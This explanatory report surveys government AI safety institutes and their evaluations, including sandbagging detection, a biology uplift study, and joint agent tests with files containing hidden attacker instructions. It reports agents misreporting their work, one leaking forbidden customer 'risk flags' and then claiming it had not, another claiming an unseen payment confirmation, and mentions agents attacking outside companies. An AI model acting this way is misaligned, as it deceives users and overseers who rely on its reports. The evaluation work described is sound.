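Its staff also checked whether models were hiding abilities, which is called sandbagging. They searched over 2,700 old test records with an automated monitor and found no model reasoning about doing badly on purpose. They also tested their detection methods on models they had prompted or trained to underperform. Detectors that read a small model's internal activity worked well, but they were less accurate with a larger model on a more complicated task. Finding nothing in the old records is therefore weak evidence that the most capable models are not sandbagging.

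### Biology and novices in the laboratory

In late 2024 the institute withheld its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The Trends Report included some biology results a year later, but only as trends across models. On the institute's private biology questions, people with doctorates scored 38% and the best models scored up to about 61%.

The most useful evidence comes from a study in which the institute asked people without scientific training to write a procedure for recovering a virus, using either an AI model or only the internet. The odds of writing a workable procedure were 4.7 times higher with AI, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9. This doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If one in ten succeeded with the internet alone, about one in three would have succeeded with AI, and if half did, 82% would have with AI. The report gives neither the success rates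 nor the number of participants, so readers can't tell how many novices AI helped to write a workable procedure.

The institute's claim about practical work is weaker. It wrote that in its internal studies novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with an AI model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no numbers and no results for a comparison group. Keener participants may have used the model more and also worked more carefully, so the pattern doesn't prove that the model helped.

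Developers publish a good deal about biology, as OpenAI did for o1, so the institute filled a smaller gap there than in persuasion. Its advantage was that it could set the same tasks for several companies' models. It also checked some AI-written procedures in a laboratory, and these checks support its scoring system better than a language model's marks alone would.

### Results that name no model

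The Trends Report doesn't name models or companies. The institute said its purpose was to show general trends, not to compare developers. Anonymity may also make companies more willing to give access. But without a model's name, readers can't compare the institute's result with the developer's system card to see whether it repeated, confirmed, added to or contradicted the company's claims. The jailbreak comparison is also ambiguous, because the two models may come from different companies. If they do, the gap between 10 minutes and seven hours might reflect one company's greater effort instead of progress over six months.

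Outsiders can check the persuasion chapter because the 2025 preprint names the models. The chapter's charts refer to Models A, B and C. The preprint identifies B as the older GPT-4o, and A and C as the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, though not which is which. It also reveals a mistake in the Trends Report, which says that persuasiveness increased with size among both open and commercial models. Among commercial models, the researchers measured an increase of only 0.3 points for each tenfold rise in computing power, with a margin of error from −1.2 to 1.9, so they found no reliable link. Outsiders have no comparable way to check the biology results.

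### The Alignment Project

The institute also funds outside alignment research through its Alignment Project. In February 2026 the UK government said the fund totalled £27m and announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. Grants can be as large as £1m. The government also promised a second round, though the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* web page describes applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

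OpenAI contributed £5.6m, about a fifth of the total. The UK AI Security Institute also lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the backers, along with the Canadian and Australian governments' institutes and several charities. Company money is less worrying in a research fund than in the institute's testing budget, because the fund doesn't judge the donors' models. It could still make the institute reluctant to back projects that would embarrass a large donor. Publishing how it chooses between applications would help address that concern.

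The fund builds expertise inside government only indirectly. Staff learn by reading proposals and following the results, and some grant-holders may later join or advise the institute, but most of the knowledge stays with the universities and companies that do the work. The persuasion studies brought more expertise into government because researchers who worked for both the institute and Oxford designed and ran the experiments.

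## Institutes in Japan, Singapore, Canada, the EU and elsewhere

The British and American institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the US launched and the UK now coordinates. The other eight members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, according to an overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI, 2026). India has an institute but isn't a member.

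At least five of the eight bodies in the table have tested AI models. They mostly used models that were already available, and they published the results without naming the models. A dash in the table means that a point is not established, rather than "none".

| Body | Founded under | Staff and money | Access to unreleased models | Test tools | Models it ran in published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
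| EU AI Office | European Commission | Over 140 staff (mid-2026) | No hands-on access to frontier models in May 2026 | Used the UK's Inspect | Two open models, on hacking (July 2025) |
| Japan | Economy ministry and Digital Agency | 31 staff, some with other posts (April 2026); ¥8.8bn in extra funds (fiscal 2025) | Agreement with Anthropic on sharing methods (October 2025) | A checker for harmful answers, built by NEC and others | None of its own (April 2026) |
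| Singapore | Infocomm Media Development Authority | — | — | Moonshot, and its own system for testing agents | Fraud and data leaks (July 2025); data leaks with South Korea (June 2026) |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | — | — | Its own system, built on Inspect | Variations on the network's tests (July 2025); data leaks with Singapore (June 2026) |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | — | — | — | No documented runs |
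| France | Defence and national security secretariat, with the economy ministry | — | — | Its own marking prompt | One model on its own machines (July 2025) |
| Australia | Department of Industry | — | — | Used the UK's Inspect | Two open models, on hacking (July 2025) |
| India | Electronics and IT ministry | — | — | — | Not in the network's joint tests |

### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024 to help enforce the EU's AI Act. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Neither the British nor the American institute has such a power.

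Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. If the answers aren't enough, its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. A developer with inadequate safeguards can be fined up to €15m or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

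Until August the office had to rely on developers' goodwill. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer (The Decoder, *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Commission hadn't decided which of its departments would use OpenAI's model. Anthropic later offered access to Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission but is separate from the AI Office.

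The law may have helped the Commission get information even before it took effect, because companies that expect a regulator to be able to fine them have good reason to keep it informed. On 31 July, two days before the powers began, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their models' attacks on outside companies before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

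The Commission's powers are less useful for testing a model before release, because the Act applies to models on the European market. A developer that keeps a model out of Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, probably has no duty to show it to the AI Office.

### Does the office have the staff?

In mid-2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU could enforce its rules on advanced models (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Forkast, a trade news site, put the office's total headcount at roughly 165 in August, though that may include unfilled posts.

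The safety unit is therefore less than half the size of the UK institute's technical staff, and it also supports legal work. The think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Staff outside the safety unit also supervise these models, so the shortfall is smaller than the gap between 40 and 160.

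The EU AI Office has hired some people with the right experience, including early recruits Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. But Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office still had no head for the safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. The office seems to have found a senior scientist by the time enforcement started, because the Commission's announcement introduced a Professor Abate and described the professor's research on verifying and controlling AI systems as "at the heart of the AI Office's mandate" (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

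The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Hiring contractors is faster than recruiting staff, and the UK institute similarly hired SpecterOps to help build its simulated networks. However, there are few qualified evaluators, and the office still needs enough expertise to direct contractors' tests and recognize poor work.

### The first binding requests

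The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than a month after its powers took effect. Mondaq describes two sets. One asked developers about the safety and security of their models, including protection against physical, human and AI-related threats, and about independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Virkkunen confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

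The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. It asked for those summaries and for an explanation of how each company complied with copyright law. A request doesn't imply that a company has broken the law. Arab48, a news site, reported on 11 October that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that the Commission was still reviewing the answers.

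A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers to the EU AI Office's information requests risks a fine, which gives the office a power that the voluntary institutes lack. But the requests gather what developers and their chosen evaluators already know. An official who reads that an outside laboratory spent three days testing a model has to judge whether three days was enough, much as the FAA had to judge Boeing's paperwork on the 737 MAX. The office will show more of its own expertise if it runs a test under Article 92 of the AI Act and finds something the paperwork left out.

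The best public evidence that the AI Office's staff can run such a test is the network's exercise on AI agents. In July 2025 the office was one of only three members to run the hacking tests, and it said it contributed "deep technical expertise" (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025)).

### Joint tests by the network

The network's second joint exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes that exercise. The third exercise, whose results were published in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. Nine members took part in it, but the US did not.

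Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) described the third exercise in full in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. They wrote that it focused primarily on learning how to test agents, rather than on the test results. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered hacking.

Singapore led the first part and ran the main tests on Moonshot, a Singaporean test program unrelated to the Chinese AI company of the same name. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but included a file containing an attacker's hidden instructions, or were vague enough that the agent might send private data to the wrong person. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data could move.

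The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These figures understate the models' safety, because a model also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use its tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed in execution. A model that gets better at using tools can therefore look safer without behaving any more carefully.

The exercise also tested whether language models can replace human markers. Two models judged every run, and people then marked the same runs. One model disagreed with the people in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the people. Both classified as harmless a task in which an agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so an institute that relies on automatic marking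 will make more mistakes in the languages that large developers are least likely to check by hand.

### What changes a hacking score

The UK led the hacking part and, with the EU and Australia, ran two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. All three started from the same settings, then each changed a few to see what affected the scores.

- **Choice of test.** This mattered most. Both models did far worse on Cybench.
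- **Prompts and tools.** Rewording the agent's instructions or taking away one of its tools made no significant difference.
- **Temperature.** Higher values of this setting, which makes answers more random, lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. The second model's other settings already limited its randomness.
- **Token limit.** One model hit its limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely helped.
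- **Number of attempts.** The uncertainty in the scores fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

The finding on token limits may already be out of date. The two models in the exercise gained little beyond one million tokens, but the UK institute later found that small token budgets understate what the newest models can do. Five attempts could also be too few for measuring Pass@10, because one model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not others.

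The three governments didn't work fully independently. They used a version of Cybench that the US centre had built, and the UK helped standardise the set-up around Inspect.

Seah and colleagues identified the models only by letters, so readers can't compare the scores with a developer's system card. They described both models in the hacking part as open, and nothing in their description of the others suggests that any was unreleased. The exercise therefore built the members' skill at testing without giving them privileged knowledge.

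### Singapore and South Korea run the same test twice

Singapore's institute probably has the fullest public record of testing among the national institutes in the table. Its most informative study, conducted with South Korea's institute, is *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). The study tested whether agents leak private information during ordinary office work, when nobody is attacking them.

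Each institute wrote six scenarios. In one of Singapore's, an agent arranges a meeting with another company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting mention that the agent's own company is considering a lawsuit against the other, and the agent must share this only with its colleagues. In one of South Korea's, an agent passes a customer's details to two partner firms, each of which is allowed to see different parts.

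Both institutes ran all 12 scenarios on the same three models, with ten attempts at each. Singapore used its own system and South Korea built one on Inspect. In both, another language model played the human user and a judge checked each run against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria. The judge marked correctness and safety separately, which avoids the problem with the network's pass rates. If an agent never sent the email, the judge recorded whether it leaked anything as "not applicable" rather than safe.

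The table shows the share of runs that met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| Scenarios written by | Model | Singapore's system | South Korea's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 17% | 15% |
| Singapore | B | 58% | 35% |
| Singapore | C | 23% | 27% |
| South Korea | A | 21% | 20% |
| South Korea | B | 36% | 32% |
| South Korea | C | 19% | 18% |

On this strict measure, five of the six pairs of scores are within five points, although Baek and colleagues emphasised the differences and took them as a sign of how hard such a test is to reproduce. Some of the remaining difference arises because Singapore left out 17 runs that hit its step limit. If those runs count as failures, its scores on the South Korean scenarios become 20%, 33% and 17%, within two points of South Korea's.

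The exception is model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the gap was 23 points. Chance would produce a gap that large in a single comparison only 1 to 2% of the time, but in at least one of six comparisons perhaps 6 to 10% of the time. Almost all of the gap concerns whether the model finished the job correctly. The institutes agreed on safety, with model B meeting every safety criterion in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98% of South Korea's. Two teams with separately built systems therefore confirmed each other's main safety result, which is better evidence of skill than agreement between testers who share code.

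The study also found failures that would not be visible in an agent's final answer. An agent handling a refund noted that it must not reveal the customer's internal "risk flags", revealed them to the customer, and then reported that it hadn't. Another claimed to have seen a payment confirmation that never appeared and added the unconfirmed flights to a calendar. In Singapore's runs of a scenario with a pushy customer, models A and C completed the task correctly every time but broke at least one safety rule in every run.

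Two of the models were closed and one was open-weight, and all three were available through ordinary commercial interfaces. A university could have done the same work, but the institutes chose their own question instead of taking one from a system card.

### Guidance instead of testing

Japan's institute, J-AISI, has worked mostly on guidance. It lists a guide to evaluating AI systems, a guide to attacking them to find faults, and handbooks on data quality, responding to incidents and appointing a chief AI officer. It also helped lead the network's joint tests.

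Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) wrote in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, a plan for strengthening Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), that AISI could neither build its own evaluation tools nor carry out evaluations. A national research institute made one of the data sets that AISI shared abroad, and NEC and other contractors built AISI's tool for detecting harmful answers. The Cabinet Office blamed a lack of people and money, and concluded that AISI had ended up producing only guides for companies.

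The institute's funding has since grown quickly. Its supplementary budget was ¥380m in fiscal 2024, and the government set aside ¥8.8bn in fiscal 2025 to strengthen it, some of which will pay for research elsewhere. At the exchange rate implied by the Cabinet Office's figures, ¥8.8bn is about £44m, or two-thirds of what the UK institute receives in a year, though it is a one-off sum. The plan is to grow from 31 staff to 60 and then to 100 by fiscal 2028, and the prime minister has set a goal of 200. The ruling party also wants the institute to be able to pay experts more than civil servants earn.

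Japan's AI Safety Institute will need more than money to become a testing body. The Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend it 13 officials for one to two years, eight of whom would do administration or work on guidelines and certification. The institute is hiring researchers separately. Its agreement with Anthropic covers sharing information, developing tools and exchanging views, but the Cabinet Office's summary doesn't mention early access to models.

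The case for guidance is that most organisations use AI models without building them. A hospital that buys a chatbot needs to know how to test it on its patients' questions, and a British report on whether the underlying model can break into a network won't help much. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* describes Japan's approach as "adoption-first", with the institute building trust through technical advice instead of bans. Ten governments testing the same model for the same dangers would also waste effort, and developers would be unlikely to give all of them early access. Smaller institutes can contribute knowledge of the languages in which automatic judges did worst, which the British and American institutes can't easily supply.

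This is a good argument against copying the UK institute everywhere, but a weaker one against testing at all. When Singapore and South Korea ran their agents, they found that the model playing the user sometimes invented facts or started behaving like the assistant. Someone writing a guide to testing agents without such experience would probably miss this problem or repeat advice developers had already published.

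Dividing the work also requires the countries with access to share what they learn. Australia has no assurance of getting the results, but it has its own reasons to want them, because AI systems under test had reportedly targeted an Australian government website, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. By late October Japan was seeking wider access to American companies' advanced models, though mainly to find weaknesses in government systems, according to a Nikkei report summarised in AzerNEWS's *Japan may seek expanded access to US AI models*.
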